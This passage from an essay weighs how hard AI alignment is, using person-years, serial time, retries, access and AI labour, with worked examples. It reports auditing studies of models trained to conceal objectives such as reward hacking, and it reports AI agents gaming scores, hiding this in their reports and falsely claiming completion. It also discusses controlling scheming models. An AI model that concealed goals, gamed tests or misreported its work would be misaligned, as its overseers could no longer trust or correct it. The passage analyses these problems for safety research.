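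In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and breakthroughs on a valid approach come twice as fast if the problem is easy. The best strategy is to work on the first approach for 1.06 units of time. If it hasn't succeeded by then, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 60% by Bayes' rule, and the probability that the approach is valid falls to 41%. The solver then spends the same amount of time on a second approach. If that fails too, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 69%, but the probability that the first approach is valid goes back up to 43%. This is because the second failure is some evidence that even valid approaches are slow on this problem, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach.

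The solver therefore returns to the first approach and divides the time between the two for a while before spending effort on a third. A solver who knew how hard the problem was would never go back to an abandoned approach. As the solver keeps failing on the same few approaches and becomes convinced that all of them are flawed, the probability that the problem is hard moves back towards the original 50%, because work on a flawed approach would have failed whether or not the problem was hard.

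Wu's model makes it harder to treat the amount of work as a property of the problem alone. In the model, the share of valid approaches and the rate of breakthroughs are properties of the problem, but the expected amount of work also depends on how the solver divides it among approaches. Wu adds an investor who funds an entrepreneur in return for part of the reward, and finds that the entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries too few new ones. Changing how the two share the reward changes the expected amount of work, even when the problem and the solver's ability stay the same.

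### Olah's scale in person-years

Chris Olah's scale, which Martin expanded into ten levels, has five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. People use it to argue about humanity's chances, as Michael Dickens does against Evan Hubinger of Anthropic in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*. The labels have no unit, but the forum post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) converts the middle three to person-years and compares them with the work done on alignment so far.

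| Task | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | 1700 to 1900 |
| Apollo, with the rocketry that led up to it | About 3.5 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P versus NP | 6,000 to 60,000, including work still to come | 1971 onwards |
| Alignment so far | 3,600 to 27,000 | 2001 to 2026 |

These figures are very rough, and the author got them mainly by asking language models for Fermi estimates, which multiply guesses about each part of a quantity. For alignment, estimates from one version of Claude ranged from 3,800 to 12,600 person-years, while those from ChatGPT, after further research, went as high as 26,000, even though both relied mainly on the same count of researchers. The author couldn't find a clear reason for the gap, so the range in the table combines the lowest and highest results, plus a small allowance for research into how neural networks learn.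 Mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP so far, and the total for that problem depends on what the author calls a very arbitrary guess about how much of the work is complete.

The rows also measure different things. The steam engine figure covers only safety work, including 10,000 to 20,000 person-years by boiler inspectors. The Apollo figure covers all the work, because the author found it hard to separate the safety of a Moon rocket from the rest of its engineering. This is partly why the Apollo figure is more than 100 times the steam engine figure.

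The count of researchers comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If the field grew steadily, it did a little over 2,000 person-years of work in those three years. That total makes the low end of the alignment range more plausible than the high end, although the forum post includes some part-time researchers whom McAleese leaves out.

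Suppose researchers have spent 10,000 person-years so far, close to the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Doubling that would take about nine years if the field stayed at 1,100 people, or about four if it kept growing as it did from 2022 to 2025. In the worked example, the doubling has a 10% chance of success in either case, but only the growing field would complete it within five years.

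In the forum post, the author estimates how hard alignment is by comparing it with other fields after the same amount of work, between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and physicists had worked out much of thermodynamics. It reached 27,000 around 1900, when it was nearly finished. Rocketry reached 3,600 around 1945, when the best rocket was Germany's V-2, and 27,000 around 1954, when most informed observers would have said that a crewed Moon landing was decades away or more. The author thinks alignment is less advanced than steam engine safety was at the same point but more advanced than rocketry was, and guesses that it is 10% to 20% complete. That implies a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years.

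This comparison depends on knowing which past work will turn out to matter. If aligning a superhuman system requires an idea that nobody has had yet, most of the work so far may contribute nothing, and "20% complete" has no clear meaning. According to the forum post, MIRI once had hopes for mathematical approaches such as decision theory but now focuses more on persuading people to pause AI development. In Wu's terms, MIRI's lack of success could mean that alignment is hard or that those approaches were flawed. Someone who blames the approaches has less reason to expect other approaches to fail.

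### Why P versus NP ranks above Apollo

Olah's scale ranks P versus NP as harder than Apollo, but its estimated labour is a small fraction of Apollo's and in roughly the same range as that of steam engine safety. The scale therefore can't measure person-years alone. According to the forum post, beyond Apollo it measures how much a problem needs a new way of thinking, which money and extra staff can't reliably produce.

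NASA's programmes from 1958 to 1972 used 3.2 to 3.6 million person-years, an average of more than 200,000 people at a time, while work on P versus NP has averaged between 55 and 110 people. Few people are qualified to work on P versus NP, and the forum post expresses doubt that anyone could expand the effort much without help from very capable AI. A budget of 100,000 person-years would be far too small for Apollo and more than the estimate for P versus NP, but it might still not produce a proof, because more person-years don't necessarily bring insight or a faster result.

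"As hard as P versus NP" can therefore mean that alignment needs a vast amount of work, which a richer or more determined society could do. It can also mean that alignment needs a kind of work that few people can do, in which case the same society might spend a great deal and gain little. The author doubts that alignment is hard in this second way, because safety in most fields, such as aviation and nuclear power, comes from adding many layers of precautions and fixing many small faults, though cryptography depends more on single deep ideas. But the author can't rule out that some essential precaution in alignment still needs a conceptual breakthrough.

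### The state of P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can always find one quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku, where finding the solution can be slow but checking it takes seconds. Most computer scientists think the answer is no (P ≠ NP). In early December 2026 the question was still open, but AI systems had solved several closely related problems.

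On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns the permanent and the determinant, two similar formulas that each turn a square grid of numbers into a single number. The proofs show that as the grid grows, computing the permanent takes far more additions and multiplications than computing the determinant. The forum post had listed this comparison as one of the promising lines of attack on P versus NP.

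Two days later, after OpenAI had also proved a limit on how fast any method can multiply large grids of numbers, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". But Lance Fortnow, another computer scientist, writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. He thinks nobody has a good approach, and compares giving the problem to language models with getting many cavemen to work together to reach the Moon. The November proofs make this comparison less convincing, because Aaronson had not expected the limit on multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

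If an AI system proves P ≠ NP next year, people will have spent about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on the problem and the machine will have done the rest. Without AI, people might have needed ten times as many person-years to prove the same theorem. A threshold in human person-years therefore depends on the tools people have as well as on the problem. A forecaster could count the machine's work too, but would have to convert computing time into human labour, and the conversion rate has been changing quickly.

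The same applies to alignment. The forum post suggests that a data centre full of nearly aligned AI systems, each close to a human genius, might do millions of person-years of research in a few years. Even an Apollo-sized problem could then be feasible. But mathematics may be a poor guide to alignment. The VP ≠ VNP proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so people could use the results without trusting the system that found them. No comparable program checks whether an AI system is aligned, so people would still have to supervise, test and repeat much of the work.

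### The alignment tax

Another measure compares two lengths of time. The term "alignment tax" often refers to the extra cost of making a system aligned, but it can also mean this ratio:

One measure of the difficulty of AI alignment is the number of years it would take to build AGI if humanity waits until it is more than 95% confident that the AGI is safe, divided by the number of years it would take as things stand.

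A ratio of 1 would mean that caution adds no time. Suppose AGI will arrive in 10 years as things stand, but would take 15 if humanity insisted on 95% confidence. The ratio is 15/10, or 1.5. If investors then put more money into AI development, so that AGI will arrive in 5 years while the careful route still takes 15, the ratio becomes 15/5, or 3. Alignment appears to have become twice as hard, although researchers have the same work to do. A treaty that delayed AGI to 15 years would bring the ratio down to 1 without any new results in alignment research.

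The numerator also depends on more than technical facts. Fifteen years with 1,000 researchers is less work than fifteen years with 100,000. A society that insisted on 99% confidence would probably have to wait longer than one that accepted 95%. Faster AI development could shorten the careful route, because researchers would have capable systems to study sooner. If that route fell from 15 years to 12, the ratio would still rise, to 12/5, or 2.4.

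A ratio also doesn't show how long the delay is. Three years compared with two and thirty years compared with twenty both give a ratio of 1.5, but society would have to wait one extra year in the first case and ten in the second.

That delay is the time *T* that had to fit within the lead time *L* in Yudkowsky's 2021 chat. In the example, *T* is 15 − 10, or 5 years, without the investment. When investment brings AGI forward, *T* is 15 − 5, or 10 years. A developer with a seven-year lead would succeed without the investment and fail with it, although both cases require the same 15 years of alignment work.

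## Time, people, money, access and retries as separate requirements

Ten people working for a hundred years and a thousand people working for one year both supply 1,000 person-years, but few research problems could be solved by both. The inputs required for alignment are therefore a set of combinations rather than a single number. One combination might be 20 years, 500 researchers, $10 billion, full access to the models and three retries. Another, with 12 years and 3,000 researchers, might also be enough because the extra people make up for the missing years. A society can solve the problem if it provides at least as much of every input as one of these combinations requires, assuming it can leave any surplus unused.

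If inputs could always replace one another at a fixed rate, a single total would be enough. A count of person-years assumes that people and years can be exchanged in this way.

### Serial and parallel work

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks time is the hardest input to replace. He distinguishes parallel work, which many people can do at once, from serial work, whose steps must be done in order. Adding people does not shorten serial time, the calendar time those steps take.

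In Soares's toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that 180 people could finish together in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, four people can finish the slow pieces with a year to spare. If new research completed all 900 person-years of parallel work but brought AGI two years closer, it would do 90% of the labour and still make alignment fail, because only 24 years would be left for work that takes 25. Soares uses the example to argue against researchers who defend making AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more.

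Computer scientists know the general limit as Amdahl's law. If a project has *S* years of serial work followed by *W* person-years that *n* people can share equally, then

duration = *S* + *W*/*n*.

If a problem requires 20 years of serial work (*S*) and 1,000 person-years of parallel work (*W*), one person would need 1,020 years, 100 people would need 30, 1,000 people would need 21, and 10,000 people would need 20.1. Adding people can never speed up the work by more than a factor of (*S* + *W*)/*S*, which here is 1,020/20, or 51.

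Soares thinks that observing how current AI systems behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once, while theory is mostly serial. Someone like Einstein may have to spend years rebuilding a field's basic concepts, and sometimes a new generation has to grow up with half-right ideas before anyone finds better ones. If alignment needs three such changes, he doubts that five years would be enough, however large the field. He offers no measurements, and says that even 25 years feels fast to him.

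One commenter objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, whereas engineering often speeds up in wartime, when many more people work on it. Another answered that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that many engineers could help once someone works out how to do it in principle.

A commenter pointed out that researchers may need the results of parallel work to know which serial work to start. Two years of experiments could then be worth more than an earlier start if they stopped a team from spending 25 years on the wrong theory. Another commenter asked whether building an unaligned AGI also has slow serial steps. If it does, researchers who do only the parallel part of that work would not bring AGI much closer, and Soares's trade would look less dangerous.

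### Whether researchers stack

Soares has also said that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people do not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, capable newcomers mostly start their own research programmes. He says that Yudkowsky's work does not speed up Christiano's, and that three later arrivals each took yet another direction. He tried several ways to get research leaders to work together on one approach, but none worked. He guesses that colleagues and support staff can make one leader about twice as fast.

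He illustrates this with a model he calls crude, in which every leader's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Adding a tenth leader would therefore not produce a solution any sooner.

A commenter found the fixed 30 years odd and suggested treating the time to success as random. Suppose each approach has the same chance of success every year and takes 30 years on average. With *n* independent leaders, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is roughly *n* times as high, and the expected wait for the first success is 30/*n* years. Ten leaders would need three years on average, the same as if their efforts had added together perfectly.

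Another commenter noticed that Soares would still be right if every approach took some minimum time. Call this minimum *m*, and keep the average at 30 years. The expected wait is then

*m* + (30 − *m*)/*n*.

If *m* is 10, ten leaders need 12 years on average and a thousand need just over 10. Adding more leaders can't bring the average below *m*, just as adding processors can't bring running time below *S* in Amdahl's law.

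Several people replied that most approaches probably lead nowhere. If each approach has a 5% chance of working and takes 30 years, a single leader has a 5% chance of success, while 20 leaders with independent approaches have a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. A solution would still take 30 years, but the extra people make finding one much more likely.

Soares's evidence is his acquaintance with a handful of research leaders known mainly for theoretical work. One commenter blamed the field's habits, saying that academic journals push researchers to build on earlier results, while people in alignment often get more credit, and have more fun, when they invent their own framework. If so, part of the serial time comes from the field's incentives and would shrink if they changed. Another commenter estimated that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, and knew of no group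 that had sped this up.

### Two problems and two societies

Suppose that problem X needs 30 serial years and 50 researchers, and that problem Y needs 5 years and 500,000 person-years of work. X might be a theory that needs several successive revisions, and Y might be a huge system in which people have to check every part. One society has 8 years and 100,000 researchers, and another has 40 years and 1,000 researchers.

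| Society | Total labour | Problem X | Problem Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years, 100,000 researchers | 800,000 person-years | Fails, 22 years short | Succeeds |
| 40 years, 1,000 researchers | 40,000 person-years | Succeeds | Fails, 460,000 person-years short |

The two societies would rank X and Y in opposite orders of difficulty and both would be right, so no single ranking holds for every society. X takes 1,500 person-years, less than 1% of the labour that Y takes, but the society with 20 times as much labour as the other can't solve it.

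Some rankings do hold for every society. A problem that needed 4 years and 160 person-years would be easier than both X and Y, because any society that could solve either of them could also solve this one. Similarly, building an aligned AGI is at least as hard as building an AGI, aligned or not, because anyone who has built an aligned AGI has built an AGI. But this ranking doesn't show how much time alignment adds, which could be a week or a century.

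Two people can agree that alignment is very hard while picturing problems as different as X and Y. Soares's model resembles X, so he wants more years. Someone who expects safety to come from thousands of small precautions, as in aviation, is picturing something closer to Y and might prefer to hire more people.

### The first critical try

The number of attempts allowed is a separate constraint from time, people, money and access. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that attempts at alignment are limited, and that most of the danger comes from this limit. It applies at the first critical try, which is the first time anyone operates a system so capable that nobody could correct an alignment failure afterwards. He gives the example of a system that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody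 would survive a failure at the dangerous level to learn from it.

Yudkowsky says that people could solve alignment in 100 years with unlimited retries. He imagines them going back four years whenever an AGI destroys everything, which allows about 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, having 25 attempts instead of one would raise the chance of at least one success from 10% to 93% (1 − 0.9²⁵), even if people learned nothing from their failures.

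Yudkowsky also separates the limit on retries from the shortage of time. In one hypothetical case, researchers have a deadline but can safely retry with the full-powered system as often as they like. In another, they have unlimited time but only one critical try. He writes that either challenge alone would gravely threaten humanity by historical standards, and he thinks we face both.

The limits on time and retries affect each other. Each attempt takes time, so a society with eight years and two-year attempts gets four tries even if failure does no harm. A society with one try and plenty of time can use the time to improve its chance of success. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, two months after Apollo 10 rehearsed the mission to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

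Whether this helps with alignment depends on how closely a weak AI system resembles a dangerous one. Yudkowsky expects many problems, such as a system behaving well to deceive its developers, to appear only in very capable systems. If deception is typical in when it appears, about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear even later. Researchers could deliberately create some of these problems early, in models too weak to do harm. Yudkowsky accepts that this could help, but only if researchers correctly predict what will go wrong and find solutions that still work in stronger systems.

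### Access and the auditing experiments

Researchers have begun to create such problems deliberately, by training models to hide something and asking other people to find it. These experiments also give some evidence about access, or what researchers are allowed to inspect or change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) explains that outside researchers often have only "black-box" access, which lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs. A company's staff may have "white-box" access to the model's internal workings and training process. Companies are becoming more restrictive about their data and models as competition grows. A thousand outside researchers may therefore accomplish less than the same number inside.

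In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its trainers did not intend, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access to the model searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues contrast this result with a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

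Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, since they also differ in skill and luck, and a team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which starts afresh each time. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. They implanted each behaviour by training one set of models on example conversations and another on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. This gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

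The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts on each model with each configuration. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with prompts from a second AI | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's side of a chat, with prompts from a second AI | 53.2% |
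| Starting the model's answers for it, with prompts from a second AI | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box tools. Their techniques did no better than ordinary chat without a second AI to supply varied prompts. The agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the attempts where it could make the model continue raw text, it never did.

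White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker method against confession, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models that had the stronger training against confession. Attempts to make a model more honest often led it to admit to faults it did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

The value of a tool also varied with the behaviour. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a white-box tool that breaks internal activity into recognizable features, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Other models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped with these models, but making them write the user's side of a chat exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

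Researchers may still need white-box access. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a better investigator might learn more from the same information. The hidden behaviours came from narrow extra training, so they may be unlike misalignment that develops by itself. None of the tools let the agent read the training data. Some of the black-box techniques also require more than an ordinary chat window, so a company could withhold them from outsiders. The results do show that access helps little without the skill and labour to use it. Wider access is also risky, because the more people can copy a model's weights, the more likely someone is to steal them and end the developer's lead.

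### AI labour

The investigator in these experiments was an AI system, and AI now does a growing share of other research. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave people eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the human labour saved, and calendar time may have fallen by less.

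Some AI agents work with very little human help. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only answers from a weaker one, which were often wrong. Their score was the share of the gap between the two models that they recovered:

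(result − weak model's performance) / (strong model's performance with correct answers − weak model's performance).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could invent new methods and submit any number of answers for scoring.

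The experiment also bears on stacking. The agents shared their code and findings, but without instructions they soon settled on a few similar ideas. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, the group progressed much faster. Soares found that human research leaders scattered too widely to help one another, while these agents had the opposite problem, and in both cases doubling the number of researchers does not double the progress.

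The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but high scores did not always lead to useful methods. When Wen and colleagues tried another successful idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, for example, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which made the weak model's supervision unnecessary.

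*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that fix known faults, such as deception or a tendency to flatter users, one at a time. Benchmarks chosen in advance measure whether a fix works. Giving the agents ideas from human researchers did not improve their results. Their best method for reducing deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

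AI agents do worse when they have to come up with an important new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

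Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its final report barely mentioned it. People therefore had to check all of the models' claims. Newer models that already had information about the human method did better but still fell short of it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most of the evidence for AI progress in research comes from tasks where success is easy to verify.

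For such tasks, money can now replace people. If an agent costing $22 an hour did as much in that hour as a researcher, the 500,000 person-years in problem Y would cost about $22 billion, at 2,000 hours a year. The society with 40 years and 1,000 researchers could then solve both X and Y. The 1,500 person-years in problem X would cost only $66 million, but the society with eight years would still not have enough time.

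### Whether AI can replace serial time

Serial time includes both thinking and waiting for things to happen. AI systems can think faster than people and work day and night. They might also be able to give up a bad theory without waiting for a new generation to grow up. But a three-month training run takes an AI researcher three months too, unless someone provides more or faster computers.

Suppose that *w* of the 30 years in problem X are waiting time, and that AI does the thinking ten times as fast as people. X then takes

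*w* + (30 − *w*)/10 years.

If *w* is 3, the total is 5.7 years, so the society with eight years now succeeds. If *w* is 10, the total is 12 years and the society fails. Even infinitely fast thinking could not bring the total below *w*.

Nobody has measured *w* for alignment. The experiments by Wen and colleagues lasted only days, so they are weak evidence about work that takes people decades. Mathematics gives better evidence, since the proofs of VP ≠ VNP show that AI can sometimes replace decades of human thought. But mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research describes one way waiting could increase. If the usual first stage of training produced models that secretly work against their developers, researchers might have to repeat that stage in many different ways, which could soon require enormous computing power.

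AI can also reduce the time society has, because the same agents that speed up alignment research can speed up research into more capable AI. If AI made both ten times as fast, the 30 years in X would shrink to three, but the eight years available would shrink to less than one. Society would still have only 27% of the time it needed. Carlsmith worries most about a case in which AI speeds up only capabilities research, while alignment still depends on slow and scarce human researchers. Even if AI sped up both, he thinks extra time would remain extremely valuable.

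### When the help has to be aligned first

Carlsmith used to think about the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligence by themselves. He now calls this "the wrong question". People could first build a weaker AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and then use it for the rest of the work. He calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), following the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

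Carlsmith argues that building this assistant can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do the assistant's job. People who could solve the whole problem without an assistant could also solve it with one, but some societies might succeed only with one. Carlsmith admits that getting help first isn't always efficient, since building a robot to fold one load of laundry takes more work than folding it by hand. But he thinks alignment is probably hard enough to justify building the assistant first.

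AI labour differs from money or years because a society has to solve part of the alignment problem before it can safely use much of that labour. Suppose that 1,000 people need three years to build a trustworthy assistant and two more years to finish the work with its help. Without the assistant, the whole job takes 30 years. A society with six years succeeds, but one with two and a half years runs out of time before it has the assistant. It would need another two and a half years to succeed with AI help, or another 27 and a half without it.

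People would also need some way to build the assistant in the first place. If that took a great deal of AI help, then "on pain of circularity", as Carlsmith puts it, the help would have to come from something less than such an assistant. Whether this is possible depends on the kind of research involved. He distinguishes three kinds:

- Some research only has to improve a number, such as how often a model deceives its users.
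- Empirical research resembles ordinary science, in which experiments help people choose between explanations.
- Conceptual research has no such test, so people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the assistant will take mostly empirical work, which people are fairly good at judging. Automated empirical research could then improve the methods for judging conceptual work. If he is wrong and the assistant requires major conceptual advances, people may have to make most of them without trustworthy AI help, and problem X again describes their situation fairly well.

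AI systems could do some useful research even if they were scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Carlsmith considers using such systems temporarily for work that people can check thoroughly, while preventing them from doing harm in other ways. He calls this very dangerous and would first look for another plan. Still, getting useful research from AI does not depend entirely on solving alignment first, because people need to trust a system less when its work is easier to check.

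In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute doubt that people can check enough. They consider a plan in which people first confirm that an AI agent is not scheming, then use it to help find out whether its more capable successor is scheming. The successor helps assess the next agent, and so on up to superintelligence. They argue that the plan could end in catastrophe even if none of the agents doing the research ever schemes.

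An assessment depends on judgements that people make badly. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they must test related behaviour and judge how much to infer from the results. An agent trained to win human approval will tend to make mistakes that human reviewers miss, and some of these may be mistakes no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose to the model being tested. They also report some current behaviour that people can still catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 made false claims of completion 29% of the time.

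Even correct results can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a scheming model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption and would miss any schemer, its chance of passing them all is at least 5%, more than 8,000 times as high. When many copies of one AI system do the research, they are especially likely to share mistakes in this way.

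Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith mainly about empirical research. He compares it to ordinary science, where later experiments expose earlier mistakes. They answer that alignment lacks such safe feedback, because people may learn that an assessment was wrong only after they have deployed a misaligned system. Each time people hand work to a more capable agent, their assessment must be correct. With ten handoffs and an independent 97% chance of being right at each, the chance of being right every time is about 74%.

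## Whether "too hard to solve in time" already contains a claim about institutions

To estimate the risk of catastrophe, a forecaster has to compare what alignment requires with what society will provide. If "alignment is hard" stands for the result of that comparison, it is partly a statement about society. The argument has three steps:

1. In an estimate of catastrophe, "alignment is hard" means that researchers will not solve alignment with the inputs society provides.
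2. How much society provides is a fact about its institutions.
3. The technical premise therefore already contains an institutional claim.

If this is right, a forecaster cannot treat the difficulty of alignment and bad institutions as independent reasons for worry. But there is a serious objection to each step of the argument.

### What forecasters mean by "hard"

Carlsmith's version of the technical premise compares two engineering projects and mentions no deadline, which makes it a good counterexample to the claim about meaning. Carlsmith also treats difficulty and deployment as separate questions. He writes that if engineers could not stop planes from crashing, we would expect people not to fly. Alignment could be very hard in his sense even if nobody ever deployed a misaligned system.

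Carlsmith gives the premise a 40% probability, an estimate that depends partly on institutions. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever the circumstances. He is much less sure that it will be difficult to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, because people partly control those circumstances through monitoring, incentives and limits on what the system can do. The misaligned systems in his comparison also have to look attractive to deploy, and whether they do depends on who is judging them. His reasons for and against the premise therefore include regulation, liability, competition and differences in caution. A stricter regulator could lower his 40% estimate even if the technology stayed the same.

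Carlsmith then gives a 65% probability to the next claim, that deployed systems will seek power and do great damage. His reasons again include the number of developers, their varying caution and his pessimism about international coordination. The 65% is conditional on the technical premise being true, so reusing these reasons is not necessarily a mistake. But anyone who accepts that premise partly because competition is fierce should also expect fierce competition at the next step. Carlsmith warns that people find this kind of updating difficult and may treat the steps as less correlated than they are.

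Other estimates depend on a deadline even when they don't mention one. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%, partly because he sees a 70% chance that "we're able to solve alignment" if ordinary training is not enough. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, points out that "able" has to mean that researchers solve the problem fast enough and developers use the solution in every AI that matters. Otherwise the 70% would not justify a lower risk estimate, because a late or unused solution would not prevent the harm.

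The claim about meaning is therefore too broad, because people can call alignment hard without thinking of a deadline. But they have to assume a deadline to conclude that the difficulty will lead to catastrophe.

### Whether institutions set the inputs

Institutions do not control every limit on alignment research. If a failure at the first critical try would kill everyone, no government can grant a second attempt. A larger budget may not add many people with a talent for theory. Physical limits can also guarantee some time. Suppose nobody can build a dangerous system for eight years because the necessary computers do not exist. Researchers then have eight years under any government, and if they start at once they can finish a five-year problem.

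However, nobody has to build the system in the ninth year. Physical limits set the minimum time available, and companies and governments determine how much more there is. They also decide when to make the first critical try and how much to prepare for it. What society provides therefore depends partly on institutions, which is all the argument requires.

### Five or fifteen years, three or ten

The step to the conclusion is open to a different objection. Someone could be sure that researchers will run out of time while having no idea how much time they will get, just as someone can know that a river is deeper than a pole is long without knowing either measurement. It may therefore seem wrong to say that the technical premise contains a claim about institutions.

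Suppose alignment needs either 5 or 15 years of work, society provides either 3 or 10, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| Years needed | Years provided | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 25% | Not solved in time |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | Solved in time |
| 15 | 3 | 25% | Not solved in time |
| 15 | 10 | 25% | Not solved in time |

The probability of failure is 75%. The years needed and the years provided are independent, so learning that society will provide only three years doesn't change the 50% chance that alignment needs 15. But it raises the chance of failure to 100%, whereas learning that society will provide ten years lowers it to 50%. Someone who learns only that researchers ran out of time should raise the probability that society provided three years from one half to two thirds, because three years were provided in two of the three equally likely combinations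 that lead to failure. "Too hard to solve in time" therefore contains information about institutions even though it doesn't mention them.

How much information it carries depends on the forecaster's view of the problem. Let *s* be the probability that society provides only three years, and *h* the probability that alignment needs 15. Then

*P*(failure) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*h*.

If *h* is 50%, raising *s* from 10% to 90% raises the probability of failure from 55% to 95%. If *h* is 95%, the same change raises it only from 95.5% to 99.5%. A forecaster who was certain that alignment needs 15 years would expect failure at either value of *s*, and would learn nothing about institutions from hearing that researchers had failed.

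The objection is therefore right about extreme cases. If every plausible amount of time would be too short, or every one would be long enough, the probability of success does not depend on how much time society provides. But most forecasters seem to believe that some plausible amounts would be enough and others would not, in which case the probability does depend on the amount provided.

### Counting the institutions twice

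Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% probability to "alignment is too hard to solve in time" and a 50% probability to "society will provide only three years", then multiplies them to get 37.5%. If catastrophe follows whenever researchers run out of time, its probability is the first figure, 75%. The probability that society provides only three years and researchers fail is 50%, the sum of the two rows with three years.

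The 75% already allows for an even chance of getting ten years instead of three. Multiplying it by 50% therefore counts the effect of institutions twice and understates the risk. To find the probability of both a short period and failure, the forecaster should multiply 75% by two thirds, the probability of a short period given failure, which gives 50%.

The same mistake can also make the risk look too large. Someone might treat hard alignment and a short period as two independent ways to fail, and calculate

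1 − (1 − 0.75)(1 − 0.5) = 87.5%.

But every case with a short period is already among the failures, so the probability that at least one of the two claims is true is still 75%.

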